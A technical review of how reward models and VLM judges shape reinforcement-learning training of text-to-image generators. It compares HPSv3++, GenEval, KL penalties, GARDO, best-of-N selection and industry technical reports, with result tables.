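*HPSv3++* (2026) argues that reward models become outdated in two ways. HPSv3 was trained mostly on images from older generators, so its training covered fewer of the subtler differences between images from newer ones. RL also changes the generator's images while the reward model stays the same. In one example, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during training.

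The HPSv3++ team therefore collected new comparisons. They used Qwen-Image, which wasn't a source of HPSv3's data, to generate six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for fit to the prompt and once for looks. Both images in a pair therefore come from the same generator, as they do in GRPO. After filtering, 95,000 pairs remained for fit and 117,000 for looks.

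The filter discarded a pair whenever both HPSv3 and a 32B VLM disagreed with the human choice, which removed almost a third of the pairs. Many of these were probably annotation mistakes, but in others the people may have been right and both judges wrong. Those pairs would have been among the most useful for correcting an outdated judge. The test pairs come from the same filtered collection, so accuracy on them may be too high.

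Training had two stages. The first trained the judge on the new pairs while limiting the loss of its earlier accuracy. At each step, the program calculated one adjustment from the new pairs and another from HPSv3's old data. If the two conflicted, it removed the conflicting part of the adjustment from the new pairs. Accuracy on the new pairs rose from 67.4% to 79.8% for fit and from 67.2% to 74.7% for looks, while accuracy on the old HPDv3 test fell from 77.6% to 76.5%.

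The second stage added unlabelled images from four generators, some of them generated at different points during RL. The judge also took as input how far RL had progressed and an estimate of the generator's ability, which a small network infers from the images. Accuracy then rose to 88.1% for fit, 79.1% for looks and 86.7% on HPDv3, where the original HPSv3 reaches 76.9%.

Part of the gain on HPDv3 may not help RL. The second stage also trained the judge to rank images from different generators, and recognising the stronger generator helps on a test that compares generators. In GRPO, all the images in a group come from the same generator. The gains on the Qwen-Image pairs are more relevant because this shortcut doesn't work there.

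The developers also report that the spread of HPSv3++'s scores grew from 1.23 to 2.67 during training, while HPSv3's shrank. This is not independent evidence of a better judge, because they trained HPSv3++ to spread its scores, and to do so more at later steps. When they kept the images fixed and changed only the input that indicates how far training has progressed, the spread for SDXL's images grew from 1.24 to 1.60, so the spread can widen without the judge detecting anything new.

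### What the newer judge changed in training

The RL runs are a better test. The developers trained three generators with Flow-GRPO, changing only the judge, and measured GenEval every 100 steps. They did not use GenEval as a reward with either judge.

| Generator | Judge | Start | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | HPSv3 | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.880 | 0.870 | 0.825 |
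| FLUX.1 Dev | HPSv3++ | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.887 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.903 |
| SDXL | HPSv3 | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.848 | 0.836 | 0.807 | 0.803 |
| SDXL | HPSv3++ | 0.869 | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.831 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 0.947 | 0.955 | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.970 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ | 0.947 | 0.964 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.968 | 0.968 |

FLUX shows the kind of peak that Gao and colleagues found for text. With HPSv3, its GenEval score peaked at step 200 and later fell well below the starting value. With HPSv3++, it reached a higher peak at step 400. SDXL peaked at step 100 with both reward models, and HPSv3++ only slowed the decline. Qwen-Image with HPSv3++ peaked at step 300 and then dropped slightly below the HPSv3 run, which was still improving.

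The newer reward model, HPSv3++, does less well on other measures. By step 500, Qwen-Image's CLIPScore had fallen from 0.281 to 0.261 with HPSv3++, but only to 0.276 with HPSv3. FLUX's CLIPScore also fell further with HPSv3++. So although HPSv3++ moved the GenEval peak on FLUX, it did not prevent the generator from drifting in other ways.

Twelve people compared images from the two versions of Qwen-Image for 100 prompts and preferred the one trained with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time. The published examples come from step 300, where HPSv3++ had its largest GenEval lead on this generator. The developers chose fairly aggressive training settings and report that more cautious settings make the visual differences between the reward models less obvious. Much of a newer reward model's advantage may therefore come from letting developers train more aggressively without making the images worse.

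### GenEval has become outdated too

GenEval's detector was not trained on images from the generators that developers now test with it. In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues found that its judgements agreed with people's almost as often as people agreed with one another. By the end of 2025, its error relative to human judgement had reached 17.7% for some current generators.

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that checks each image against a list of conditions, then edits it or draws a new one if any condition fails. GenEval marked 227 of the system's images as wrong. GPT-5.5 examined these and judged that 190 of them, or 84%, did satisfy the prompt. GenEval's detector had missed a stop sign in one image and a baseball bat in another, and had counted only two apples where GPT-5.5 accepted three.

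Counting those 190 images as correct would raise EPIC's GenEval score from 90% to about 98%. But the auditor was another model, and it examined only the images GenEval had marked wrong, so the audit can't show how many incorrect images GenEval accepts. Mun and colleagues caution that 84% is not the rate at which GenEval rejects good images.

Using such a detector as the reward could still waste much of a strong generator's training. If five out of six rejected images are fine, training mostly moves the generator away from good images and towards objects that an old detector recognizes. Egashira and colleagues found that wrong rejections usually did less damage than wrong acceptances, so training may slow down more often than it collapses. GenEval's errors also make the Qwen-Image results in the table hard to interpret, since differences of about 0.01 near a score of 0.97 could come from the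 detector.

### Holding the generator back

The most common remedy, the KL penalty, does not change the reward model. He et al. measured the penalty's drawbacks. In the table below, "plain formula" means the program subtracts the group's mean score but does not divide by the spread. HPSv3 is an outside check, and diversity is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt.

| Training | Steps | Score on the trained task | HPSv3 | Diversity |
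|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text reader, no penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Text reader, no penalty, plain formula | 600 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Text reader, penalty, plain formula | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text reader, GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| Text reader, GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.0 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
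| GenEval, no penalty, plain formula | 2,000 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| GenEval, penalty, plain formula | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The penalty protected quality and diversity, but after the same number of steps the GenEval score was 0.81 instead of 0.95. The penalty seems to have acted like early stopping, which is how Gao and colleagues describe its effect on text. In the original Flow-GRPO runs, however, the penalty preserved image quality and the final GenEval score was still 0.95. The penalty may have steered training towards solutions that damage the images less. Alternatively, the unpenalised run may have reached 0.95 while its images were still good and deteriorated afterwards.

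The penalty can also block real improvements. He and colleagues trained the generator to draw one to nine objects, then tested it on ten. Its accuracy on ten objects rose from 1% to 28% without a penalty, but only to 9% with a strong one.

GARDO, their own method, applies the penalty only where the judge seems unreliable. For each image, it calculates the share of the other images in the batch that the image beats according to the training judge, then subtracts the average share it beats according to two other scorers, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. If an image beats 90% of the batch on lettering but only 40% and 30% according to the other two, the difference is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, a sign that its high reward may come with lower image quality. Penalising only the images with the largest differences, about 10% of the total, prevented most of the damage.

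GARDO also resets the penalty's reference whenever the generator moves too far from it, or after a set number of steps. To keep images varied, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so an unusual image gets a larger advantage, but only if it scored above average.

With these changes, GARDO learned nearly as fast as training without a penalty, and its accuracy on ten objects rose to 38%. It uses two additional reward models, which supply information that the training reward model lacks, so it can raise the limit somewhat. But HPSv3 still fell with longer training. It dropped from 9.75 to 9.51, below its starting value, when training on the text reader continued from 600 to 1,400 steps, even as the lettering score rose to 0.96. It also ended below its starting value on the GenEval task. The high diversity score is less informative,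 since GARDO rewards variety directly.

He et al. also added the two extra scorers to the reward itself, with a weight of 10% each. The generator then learned lettering much more slowly. Extra scorers may therefore be more useful for warning that scores are unreliable than as additional targets.

### Changing how training uses the scores

He et al. found that the plain formula, which avoids magnifying tiny score differences, helped only a little. The HPSv3 score rose from 8.11 to 8.32 on the text task and from 6.73 to 6.91 on GenEval (see table), still far below the original 9.70.

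Sun and colleagues go further and replace the usual advantage with

A = sign(Δ) × |Δ|^(1+γ),

where Δ is the image's score minus the group's mean and γ is a positive number. If γ were 1, an image 0.01 above the mean would count 100 times as much as one 0.001 above it, instead of 10 times. Their program then divides by the spread of the whole batch, which keeps updates to a reasonable size without inflating the differences within a single group.

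FLUX.1 Dev scored 0.67 on GenEval after training with this formula. In the RewardDance experiments, the model scored 0.66 before training, so the formula seems mainly to have prevented damage. It also outperformed the standard method on UniGenBench++, by about 2 points with short prompts and 2.6 with long ones.

If small differences in a judge's scores are mostly noise and large ones are mostly real, the formula makes the training signal more accurate by giving the large ones more weight, so the generator can gain more from the same judge. But the formula would also amplify a large systematic error, such as scores that are much too high for oversaturated images.

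### Adding a judge for each missing skill

A more direct remedy is to measure the fault that the first judge misses. Hong and colleagues built a judge called ArtifactReward from a 7B VLM without changing its weights. The reward is the probability that the VLM answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. They started with a simple question and about 200 example images. A language model then repeatedly rewrote the question based on the VLM's mistakes, until it mentioned faults such as blending errors and included an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

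ArtifactReward scored 80% on the pairs of clean and faulty images, compared with 68% for the best existing judge. Adding it to each of the four rewards brought the 7B generator's realism to between 0.63 and 0.66, from a starting value of 0.55. Training with HPS had lowered realism to 0.47, but training with both HPS and ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. The aesthetic score fell from 0.65 to 0.58, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

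This remedy raises the limit because the combined reward gives different scores to images that the original judge scored alike. GPT-4o rated these results, so human ratings would be useful, but the improvement is large and appeared with all four rewards and both generator sizes.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea to known faults. Some judges encouraged unrequested garbled text. A checker can detect this in a single image, so it penalises any image that contains it. For faults of degree, such as a gradual shift towards photorealism, the checker compares the image with one that the original generator produced for the same prompt. These penalties work only for faults that someone has discovered and described, and strong optimisation may produce others.

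### Updating the judge during training

Training the judge on the generator's latest images could help it detect new faults without anyone having to specify them. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) alternates between training the judge and training the generator. The judge learns to tell high-quality reference images from the generator's own, and the generator learns to produce images that the judge scores like the references. If the generator starts to oversaturate its colours, the judge can learn to treat oversaturation as a sign of a generated image and stop rewarding it.

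The developers also use the reference images to watch for reward hacking, which they suspect when the generated images have a higher average score than the references. This comparison is usually not available with a fixed judge.

Updating the judge can move the peak further out, as Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts for a judge retrained in stages. The limit then depends on the references. Once the judge can't distinguish them from the generator's images, its scores can't guide further improvement. If the references share a similar style, the generator may learn that style along with their quality.

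### Judging a whole set of images

A reward model that scores one image at a time can't detect that a generator draws nearly the same picture every time, since each copy may deserve a high score. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding the generator for how closely a whole set of its images resembles a set of real ones.

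The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real photographs. A neural network converts each image into a list of features, and FID compares the two sets by the averages of these features and how the features vary together. A lower distance is better. If the generator draws only one kind of dog, the features of its images vary less than those of real dog photographs, and the distance grows.

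FID normally requires about 50,000 images and gives one number for all of them, which offers little guidance for training. Li and colleagues instead keep a smaller set of generated images, replace about 1% of it with new ones, and recalculate FID. The new images all receive the same reward, which is higher when FID is lower. The researchers periodically regenerate the whole set with the latest version of the generator.

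SiT is a generator that draws from category labels such as "golden retriever" instead of written prompts. Training it with FID as the reward lowered its FID from 8.30 to 5.77 (lower is better). Training it on ImageReward instead raised its FID to 34.26, and the images became nearly uniform, with strange rainbow patterns. Comparing the two runs by FID favours the first, because FID was its reward. A similar distance based on a different feature network is a fairer check, and it also improved in the first run, from 230 to 165.

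This remedy raises the limit on diversity and realism because it measures something that a score for a single image can't. It doesn't measure how well an image fits a detailed prompt, so a text-to-image generator would still need another measure for that. It also treats real photographs as the ideal, which is less suitable when users want illustrations or scenes that couldn't be photographed.

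## Comparisons with best-of-N, checked by people

Comparing a trained generator with best-of-N selection can test whether the judge caps training, because in the ideal case training and selection with the same pass/fail judge have the same hard cap. If the trained generator still beats selection when drawing more images no longer helps, it must have learned something that selection can't supply. If selection does as well, training may have done little more than build the selection into the network.

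Bhatnagar made this comparison for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the public version of it that the Flow-GRPO developers trained on the GenEval reward. The 398 test prompts are new but follow GenEval's wording. In 258 of them, the objects are ones the reward recognises, but they are combined in harder ways than in the training prompts, such as "a red microwave, a brown broccoli, and an orange tennis racket". The other 140 use everyday objects that the reward can't recognise, such as "a crown right of a sunflower".

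Two automatic outside checks rated the images. In one, a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each object, count, colour and position. The other applied GenEval's rules to the boxes found by OWLv2, a detector that was not used in training. An image counted as correct only if it passed both. Three people also made 6,371 labels without knowing the study's hypotheses or which generator had produced each image.

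Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar specified one main test in a time-stamped plan. It compared the accuracy of best-of-16 from the original generator, with the VLM InternVL3.5-8B as the picker, to that of a single image from the trained generator. Best-of-16 was correct for 58.8% of the prompts and the trained generator for 68.0%. The same test on FLUX.1 Dev gave a similar gap of 8 points.

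### Familiar objects and new ones

The table shows the share of correct images according to the two automatic checks. The perfect picker chooses a correct image whenever there is one among the 16.

| Images | Familiar objects | New objects | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One original image | 27.2% | 67.1% | 41.2% |
| Best of 16 originals, GenEval reward picks | 43.2% | – | – |
| Best of 16 originals, VLM picks | 46.0% | 82.3% | 58.8% |
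| Best of 16 originals, perfect picker | 67.0% | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| One trained image | 54.6% | 92.8% | 68.0% |

In the table, training with the reward gave 54.6% correct images for familiar objects, while using the same reward to pick among 16 images from the original model gave 43.2%. Picking among 32 did not close the gap. Training therefore seems to have got more out of the reward than selection did.

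The human labels make the 11-point gap less certain. One person labelled the reward's picks for 80 of the familiar-object prompts and found 63.8% of those picks correct. In three later rounds, which covered all 258 of these prompts, people found 65% to 69% of the trained generator's images correct. The comparison is rough because the prompts and labellers differ, but the real gap may be much smaller.

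The result for new objects is stronger evidence against a cap, because the ideal generator would have gained nothing on these prompts. Accuracy rose from 48% to 92% for counting, from 22% to 92% for position, and from 38% to 75% for giving two objects the right colours. People judged 96% to 98% of the trained generator's images of new objects to be correct. The generator had learned to count and arrange things in general, so its gains extended beyond the objects the reward model could recognise.

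### Three possible explanations

The trained generator may lead because it moved further from the original than best-of-16 can. Best-of-16 makes no image more than 16 times as likely, and its KL divergence from the original is at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. Training has no such limit, and Bhatnagar did not measure how far the trained generator moved in this case.

Drawing more images hardly closed the gap with the VLM picker, which suggests that distance is not the whole explanation. Going from 16 to 32 images raised accuracy only from 58.8% to 60.3%. On the 156 hardest prompts, best-of-128 reached 30.9%, compared with 36.1% for a single image from the trained generator.

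The gains also varied more between prompts than simple reweighting would produce. With a perfect pass/fail judge and a KL penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor for every prompt. The average factor was about six. On prompts that ask for a position, accuracy rose from 16% to 78%, which multiplies the odds by about 18. On prompts that ask for two counted kinds of object, it rose from 10% to 16%, a factor of less than two. Reweighting by an imperfect judge could still explain this variation, because such a judge may be more reliable for some kinds of prompt than for others.

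A second explanation is that the reward's errors averaged out across prompts because they followed no pattern the network could learn. Bhatnagar did not test this directly, but several results fit it. About 85% of the log-odds gain measured by the reward also showed up in the outside checks. The reward accepted 4% to 9% of the trained generator's images that people labelled wrong, compared with 13% to 18% of the wrong images that the VLM picked from the original generator. The trained generator therefore shows no sign of having learned to draw wrong images that fool the reward.

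However, the trained model had learned to draw correct images that the reward was more likely to pass. The reward passed 83% to 86% of the trained model's correct images, but only 58% to 62% of the correct images picked from the original model's output. This doesn't harm a user who wants a correct image, but it distorts any comparison that relies on a similar detector.

The third explanation, that the generator learned a general layout skill, has the most direct support. Bhatnagar took 33 prompts with large gains and split the steps for each image between the original and trained generators. When the trained generator did the first 8 of the 40 steps and the original did the rest, 89% of the gain remained. In the reverse order, only 30% remained. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the early steps, which set the coarse arrangement of a picture.

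Starting from the same noise, the trained generator produced a correct image in 51.7% of the cases where the original had failed. Training doesn't seem to have achieved this mainly by repairing near misses, because how close the original's failed image had come, according to one check, did not predict whether the trained generator's image would pass the other check. The trained generator also draws smaller objects, which fill 17% of the image on average instead of 30%, leaving more room to arrange them.

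The second and third explanations are compatible, since a detector whose errors average out can still teach a general skill.

### When a few original images are enough

In three rounds, people compared selected images from the original generator with images from the trained one. The table shows the trained generator's lead in percentage points, which is negative where the selected original images were correct more often. Of the 398 prompts, 79 specify a position.

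| Who picks among the original images | All prompts | Without a position | With a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B VLM, 16 images, first round | 5.5 | −2.2 | 36.7 |
| 8B VLM, 16 images, second round | 6.5 | −1.6 | 39.2 |
| 38B VLM, 16 images, second round | 2.3 | −5.6 | 34.2 |
| The two automatic checks, 8 images, third round | 9.3 | −0.3 | 48.1 |
| The two automatic checks, 32 images, third round | 4.8 | −4.1 | 40.5 |
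| A person, 8 images, third round | 0.0 | −10.0 | 40.5 |

The overall lead averages two different cases. On prompts that don't specify a position, the original generator usually draws a correct image within a few tries, and the difficulty is picking it out. When a person checked the images, at least one of three from the original generator was correct for 76.2% of these prompts, and a single image from the trained generator was correct for 75.9%. On prompts that specify a position, better picking can't close the gap, because eight images from the original generator included a correct one for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained generator was correct for 92%.

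The results with a person picking the image may favour the original generator. Labellers saw its images one at a time until they passed one, so it had up to eight chances to benefit from a mistaken pass, while the trained generator had only one. Such a bias can't explain the difference on position prompts, because the original generator is far behind there.

For prompts that specified counts for two kinds of object, such as "three books and four bottles", selection was clearly better than training. In the first round, people judged 37% of the VLM's picks correct, but only 18% of the trained model's images. The training prompts specified a count for only one kind of object, which Bhatnagar suggests may be the reason. If so, the weakness comes from the choice of training prompts, since GenEval's rules can check two counts as easily as one.

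Even where selection is as accurate as training, it uses more compute per picture. If training takes 2,000 GPU-hours, as the owner of the Flow-GRPO code estimates, the trained model uses less compute in total than best-of-16 after about 267,000 prompts.

### New abilities, or rare successes made frequent?

Research on language models has often found that RL raises the chance of a correct answer on the first try, but that the original model catches up when both get many tries. This suggests that RL mainly increases how often the model gives answers it could already produce. Bhatnagar cites this work, but also a study in which longer training enabled a model to solve new problems.

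For images, Bhatnagar counted the prompts that each generator solved at least once in up to 128 tries. Both generators solved 362 of the 398 prompts, and neither solved 13. The trained generator alone solved 20, and the original alone solved 3. That last count rose to 5 after the labellers agreed on written rules for colours and counts. The original then got 1,024 tries at the 20 prompts that only the trained generator had solved, and solved 10.

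So training had made a very rare success more frequent for at least half of these prompts. Eight of the ten unsolved prompts ask for both a position and unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The original model may be able to draw these too. If it drew a correct image once in 1,000 tries, it would still fail in all 1,024 tries more than a third of the time. The automatic checks may also have rejected some correct images, since people looked only at images that passed.

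An image generator gives almost every picture some tiny probability, so this experiment can't clearly distinguish a new ability from one the generator already had but rarely showed. The difference hardly matters to a user, who won't look through a thousand images to find one with the laptop on the correct side of the pizza.

### Automatic checks that err in opposite directions

Bhatnagar asked people to decide the main comparison because the two automatic checks disagreed about it. In the table below, the lead is again how far one trained image is ahead of the VLM's pick from 16 originals, in points. The last two columns come from the first round and show the share of images each check passed, separately for images that people had labelled correct and wrong. In these columns, the figure for the picked originals comes first and the figure for the trained images second.

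| Rated by | Lead, first round | Lead, second round | Correct images passed | Wrong images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Detector | 10.8 | 10.3 | 79% / 90% | 14% / 9% |
| VLM | −0.5 | −3.5 | 95% / 95% | 35% / 19% |

The detector resembles the reward, and it overstated the lead because it rejected correct originals more often than correct trained images. Most of the difference comes from its colour check, which uses the same colour classifier as the reward and failed 14% of the correct originals but only 7% of the correct trained images. Replacing this classifier with an unrelated one left much of the bias, so training may have taught the generator to use colours that any such classifier can identify easily. The official GenEval code is biased in the same direction, and the reward is even more biased.

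The lead did not appear in the VLM check because the VLM, which resembles the picker, accepted more of the wrong originals. The picker had preferred each of these images to 15 others, so their faults tend to be ones that a VLM overlooks. A VLM from another family and one four times as large had the same weakness, and each accepted about a third of the wrong picks. A check can therefore be accurate on random images but unreliable on images that a similar model has selected.

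### When the original generator overtakes the trained one

In the concurrent study *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) let both generators draw up to 128 images per prompt. The prompts came from GenEval-2 and combine up to ten conditions. The same VLM picked the best image and scored it. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for the version of it released by the Flow-GRPO developers, and for QUPO, a training method Wang and Ying propose.

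| Images per prompt | Original | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.441 | 0.462 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

The Flow-GRPO version is clearly better with one image but slightly worse from 32 images on. To see why, rank each generator's images for a prompt from worst (u = 0) to best (u = 1), and let ΔQ(u) be the trained generator's lead at rank u, averaged over the prompts. Wang and Ying prove that its lead with N images is

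∫ ΔQ(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

A comparison using one image weights every rank equally, while a best-of-128 comparison puts half of the weight on the top 0.5% of images. Training had improved the typical image but made the very best ones slightly worse, most clearly on the prompts with the most conditions.

QUPO avoids this loss while using the same GenEval reward, so the reward is not the cause. QUPO changes only the advantage, which now measures how much an image raises the expected best score in a random subset of its group, for subsets of up to 16 images. A rare excellent image therefore gets a much larger advantage than a mediocre one, which is seldom the best in its subset. With this change, the trained generator stayed ahead of the original up to 128 images.

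The reversal did not occur for lettering or for human preferences (as predicted by HPSv2), where the trained generators stayed ahead at every N. Bhatnagar also found no reversal when both generators drew up to 32 images and a perfect picker chose the best one, although the trained generator's lead shrank from 27 points to 12. The two studies' results probably differ because Bhatnagar's prompts are simpler and closer to the training prompts.

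Wang and Ying confirmed the reversal using one VLM to pick images and a different one to check them, but people did not label any of the images. At 128 images, the generators trained with existing methods trailed the original by only 0.02 to 0.05, and results could shift by that much if a VLM overrates images that another VLM has picked. The original generator's images are also more varied, which may give it more chances to produce one that a VLM wrongly rates highly.

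### Why other GenEval-trained generators got worse

These gains seem to contradict the collapse that Tan and colleagues reported after training the same generator on the same reward. The results conflict most on positions. The score for 2D relations on UniGenBench++ fell from 82.9 to 43.6 in their experiment, while the share of correct images on position prompts rose from 16% to 78% in Bhatnagar's.

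The wording of the prompts explains part of this. All of Bhatnagar's prompts follow the training templates, and Bhatnagar cites *PromptRL*'s finding that GenEval-trained generators become less accurate when the same prompts are reworded. Long descriptions also lead to errors. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* shows images from a GenEval-trained FLUX.1 Dev that leave out requested candles, soap and a toothbrush, or show a napkin floating in mid-air. Bhatnagar found that a GenEval-trained FLUX.1 Dev improved from 46% to 70% on short template prompts.

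However, wording alone can't explain a collapse. Wang and Ying tested their own Flow-GRPO run on GenEval-2 and on ConceptMix, whose prompts also ask for things such as an artistic style. Scores for single images improved on both, rising from 0.41 to 0.45 on ConceptMix. In one example, the trained generator drew the three requested animals but often missed the graffiti style, which the GenEval reward doesn't check. A generator can therefore lose some abilities in this kind of training while its average score on unfamiliar prompts still rises.

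The KL penalty probably matters more. In both studies, the generators that transferred well were trained with one. Bhatnagar also tested a version that the Flow-GRPO developers had trained without the penalty. Its images were correct for 58% of the prompts, compared with 69% for the version with the penalty. The version without it kept most of the gain on positions and lost mainly on the other prompts. It still scored well above the original's 41%, so training without a penalty doesn't necessarily cause a collapse. The two versions may also differ in how long they were trained.

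Longer training could cause the rest of the damage. Tan and colleagues observed that performance outside GenEval fell during training, eventually below its starting level, while the GenEval score kept rising. But Wang and Ying found no such decline in their Flow-GRPO runs. With one image per prompt, the generator scored 0.204 on GenEval-2 when it had reached 0.88 on GenEval, and 0.219 when it had reached 0.91. A long run is therefore probably most harmful when little constrains the generator.

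The studies also measured different things. Bhatnagar's checks cover objects, counts, colours and positions, so they would miss most damage to the look of an image. But separate scores for appearance also changed differently. In Bhatnagar's study, the average PickScore rose slightly, from 23.06 to 23.31, and the LAION aesthetic score hardly changed. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, PickScore, reported on another scale, fell from 0.851 to 0.727. Their trained generator had probably deteriorated in ways that the public one had not, but only testing both on the same prompts would confirm this.

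## What developers report and what they expect from stronger judges

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained open generators. Companies that release image models often use several judges and far more computing power, and some publish technical reports about the training. These reports show which judges developers choose but contain little information about how much each judge contributed to the final generator.

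### The judges behind released generators

ByteDance replaced CLIP with VLMs as judges when it moved from Seedream 2.0 to 3.0. According to *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the developers tried judges with 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters, and the larger ones judged images better. RewardDance, from the same company, later measured how such judges affect the generator.

*Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) started with a smaller VLM, of 7 billion parameters, and trained it to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the first of two images was better. A rule of thumb replaced the usual human annotation in producing the training pairs.

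Alibaba's Qwen team at first gave its judge a minor role. According to *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the team did RL mainly with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse images, and used GRPO and a reward model only for small refinements. For the next version, *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an adapted form of GRPO with a separate judge for each aspect of quality.

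The later *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The judges are three fine-tuned Qwen VLMs of unreported size, one each for fit to the prompt, looks and portraits. Each judge's reward is a probability-weighted average of scores from 1 to 5, as in Z-Reward. The program calculates a separate advantage for each judge, then adds the advantages using weights that depend on the kind of prompt, so the portrait judge counts for more when the prompt asks for a person.

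NVIDIA used a single judge, a VLM that stayed fixed throughout RL, to train the 30-billion-parameter image generator in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026). The report doesn't name the VLM or its size, but it does print the full instructions. The judge gives marks from 0 to 10 for up to six aspects of fit, such as counts, positions and lettering, and another for technical quality. The reward is then

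0.7 × fit + 0.3 × quality,

with both parts rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A very low mark on one aspect also caps the whole fit score. Take the prompt "six flowers in front of a umbrella", and suppose that the judge gives an image 3 out of 10 for the count, 9 for the position and 9 for quality. With NVIDIA's weights, the average fit would be 0.48, but the low mark for the count caps it at 0.35. The reward drops from 0.61 to 0.52.

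Xu and colleagues' judge of prompt fit similarly keeps the score low if objects are missing or their number is wrong. Both designs correct a weakness of the older preference scorers, which could let an image's attractiveness make up for a wrong object count.

### Why the gains can't be credited to the judge

Qwen-Image-2.0 improved noticeably with RL. In a public arena where users choose between anonymous images, its Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193. Under the Elo formula, users would prefer the trained version about 61% of the time. Its score on Qwen-Image-Bench, which uses an automatic judge trained on the ratings of 80 professional artists, rose from 55.2 to 57.8.

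However, the trained version differs from the original in several ways. The team selected prompts, adjusted the weights of the judges, changed how training uses the generator's steps and then merged two trained generators. There is no otherwise identical run with a weaker judge. NVIDIA's report shows the effect of RL only through sample images, because all its benchmark scores are for the generator after RL.

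Xu and colleagues do report one comparison between two judges, both fine-tuned from the same type of VLM. One was trained on scores that people gave to single images, and the other on people's choices between two images. The generator trained with the first judge produced finer textures and fewer visible faults. They suggest that scores carry more information because they record how good an image is as well as which of two is better. But the evidence consists of images for three prompts, and the raters' instructions also differed. Those who compared pairs had to prioritize fit to the prompt and structural faults over texture and looks.

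OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scores 64.7 on Qwen-Image-Bench, and three other models from OpenAI and Google also score higher than Qwen-Image-2.0 does after RL. Better judges could explain part of their lead, but too little is public about these models for outsiders to tell. NVIDIA's comparison tables list even their sizes as undisclosed.

### The forecast and what it assumes

Several developers expect better VLMs to bring better generators. In RewardDance, Wu and colleagues conclude that "larger generative models require commensurately larger reward models to realize their full potential." PromptEcho uses a VLM as the judge without training it further, so developers can easily switch to a newer one.

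*Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) makes a narrower forecast. Its method asks a VLM a question about an image and adjusts the generator to make the desired answer more likely. The results depend heavily on how the question is asked, but "as open-source models improve, we expect this to become less of an issue." Judges that were less sensitive to phrasing would be easier to use, but not necessarily more perceptive.

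The broader forecast depends on four assumptions: that judges still make errors that matter, that the generator can still improve, that better judgements can be turned into a reward the generator can learn from, and that developers can afford to score every training image with a larger model.

### How often judges disagree with people

*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three sizes of Qwen3-VL chose the same image as people did from a pair of edited images. The 4B model agreed with people 60.9% of the time, the 8B model 63.6% and the 32B model 67.6%. A compressed version of the 32B model did best, at 68.0%. Agreement rose with size, but even the best judge disagreed with people on almost a third of the pairs.

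Not all of these disagreements are errors by the judge, because people often disagree with one another too. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* provides better evidence of real errors. It pairs clean images with faulty ones, and faults such as a bent tennis racket are not a matter of taste. Even the best existing judge got almost a third of these pairs wrong. The best VLMs make far fewer errors on Tan and colleagues' pairs, most of which only test whether the right objects are present. A stronger judge would therefore probably help more with structural faults than with simple arrangements of objects.

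Judges also do worse when they score images one at a time, as they usually do in RL. The table shows how often four judges agreed with people when scoring each image separately and when shown both together.

| Judge | Text-to-image, separately | Text-to-image, together | Editing, separately | Editing, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1% | 60.5% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| GLM 4.6V Flash (9B) | 48.2% | 54.7% | 68.3% | 87.2% |
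| InternVL 3.5 8B | 50.7% | 61.9% | 53.4% | 75.0% |
| UnifiedReward (8B) | 64.2% | 67.0% | 75.0% | 73.3% |

Showing both images to the three VLMs not trained as judges raised agreement by 6.5 to 25.4 points, while going from 4B to 32B parameters added 6.7 points on the other test. UnifiedReward, which its developers trained as a judge, gained little or nothing from being shown both images. Much of the weakness of a VLM without such training may therefore come from converting visual information into a numerical score.

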